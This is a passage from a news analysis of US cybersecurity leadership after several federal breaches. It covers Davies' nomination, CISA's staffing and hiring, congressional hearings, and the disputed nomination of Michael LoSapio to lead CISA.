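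The White House official said Trump decided to nominate Davies because of "overwhelming support" for her after Thursday's announcement. That may be true, but Axios had already reported on Thursday that she was the administration's choice for the permanent post. It is at least as likely that someone noticed the rule about acting officials, or that January was approaching.

Davies has worked in technology for nearly two decades, at companies including Unilever, Siemens and Estée Lauder. The Senate had confirmed her for the Pentagon job about a year earlier. A former CISA official critical of the administration told Sabin (2026), in *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment*, that she was "trusted" and could speak well on the subject.

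Clayton had become director of national intelligence in August and had since begun coordinating the government's AI policy. He now also coordinated its cybersecurity policy, while his own office was one of the victims. The former CISA official thought the change could concentrate more authority in the White House. A senior administration official replied that the jobs overlap and that Clayton meant to stay only until the Senate confirmed Davies. Combining the jobs could speed up decisions during an emergency, but it also makes one man responsible for explaining the breaches to the public and for the policies that should have prevented them.

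### CISA and Congress

Unlike the officials who spent that week denying an attack, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had argued in a speech that organizations should prepare for disruption whatever the cause. A farmer who can't get paid needs a working backup whether a hacker or a technician took down the payment system. This advice was sensible, and later events did not undermine it, but it did not address whether hackers were inside federal networks.

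Mullin made a more modest practical proposal, telling the House committee that the administration would hold a call with companies about warning customers before major upgrades. He stressed that he was not pressuring them and said the aim was to reduce fear online. Advance warnings might have calmed people during the outages, but they would not address intrusions.

Critics thought the administration lacked the people to do much more. A former senior cyber official told Sabin that "constant turnover" had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". A second CISA official said the vacuum had been "bad before" and that the government might now leave companies to explain such events to the public. CISA was still short of staff and had no confirmed leader.

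The White House rejected this account. Its spokeswoman, Liz Huston, said Trump had made cybersecurity "a top national security priority", and cited the nomination of Davies and the creation of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House group on AI that Clayton chairs. CISA was also hiring again. Andersen said about 400 candidates were in hiring or clearance checks and that the agency planned to recruit at least 600 more. That would roughly replace the 1,000 or so people it had lost, according to press reports in 2025, though new recruits will need time to learn the work.

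The critics have a stronger case on communication than on the breaches. Mullin's remark about AI and the ground stop added to the confusion. But nobody has shown that a missing director or an unfilled post let the hackers in, and Chinese state-backed hackers got into the Treasury in 2024, before Trump's cuts. Staff shortages could still have delayed discovery of the November intruders or slowed the response.

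Senators argued mostly about who should lead CISA. Trump's nominee, Michael LoSapio, was the security chief of Palantir, a data analysis company that works for the government. At his confirmation hearing on 19 November, he refused to say who had won the 2020 presidential election and denied that anyone had attacked the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Senators Thom Tillis, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, then announced holds, which prevent the Senate from approving him quickly as part of a group of nominees.

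Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, told Sabin that LoSapio lacked the independence the job required. Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, complained that he had not made the case for more resources to counter growing threats. CISA defended his technical expertise and experience. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, was more concerned with the agency's work and wanted it to help other departments find flaws in their systems, install patches and buy better technology.

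Lankford's request came closest to addressing the problem exposed that month, since ARTEX mostly attacks known flaws that nobody has patched. The request also risks encouraging hurried patching, which can bring down old systems, as became clear the same month. CISA would need enough experienced staff to help departments test the fixes as well as install them.

In the House, Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the Homeland Security Committee, pressed Mullin at the 18 November hearing to answer his letters requesting department files, which he wrote before any of the four breaches became public. Democrats want the files for investigations they plan to start in January, when they take control of the chamber and gain subpoena power. Thompson's committee will also be able to ask when CISA learned about the intruder at the Agriculture Department, and whether anyone told Mullin before he testified.
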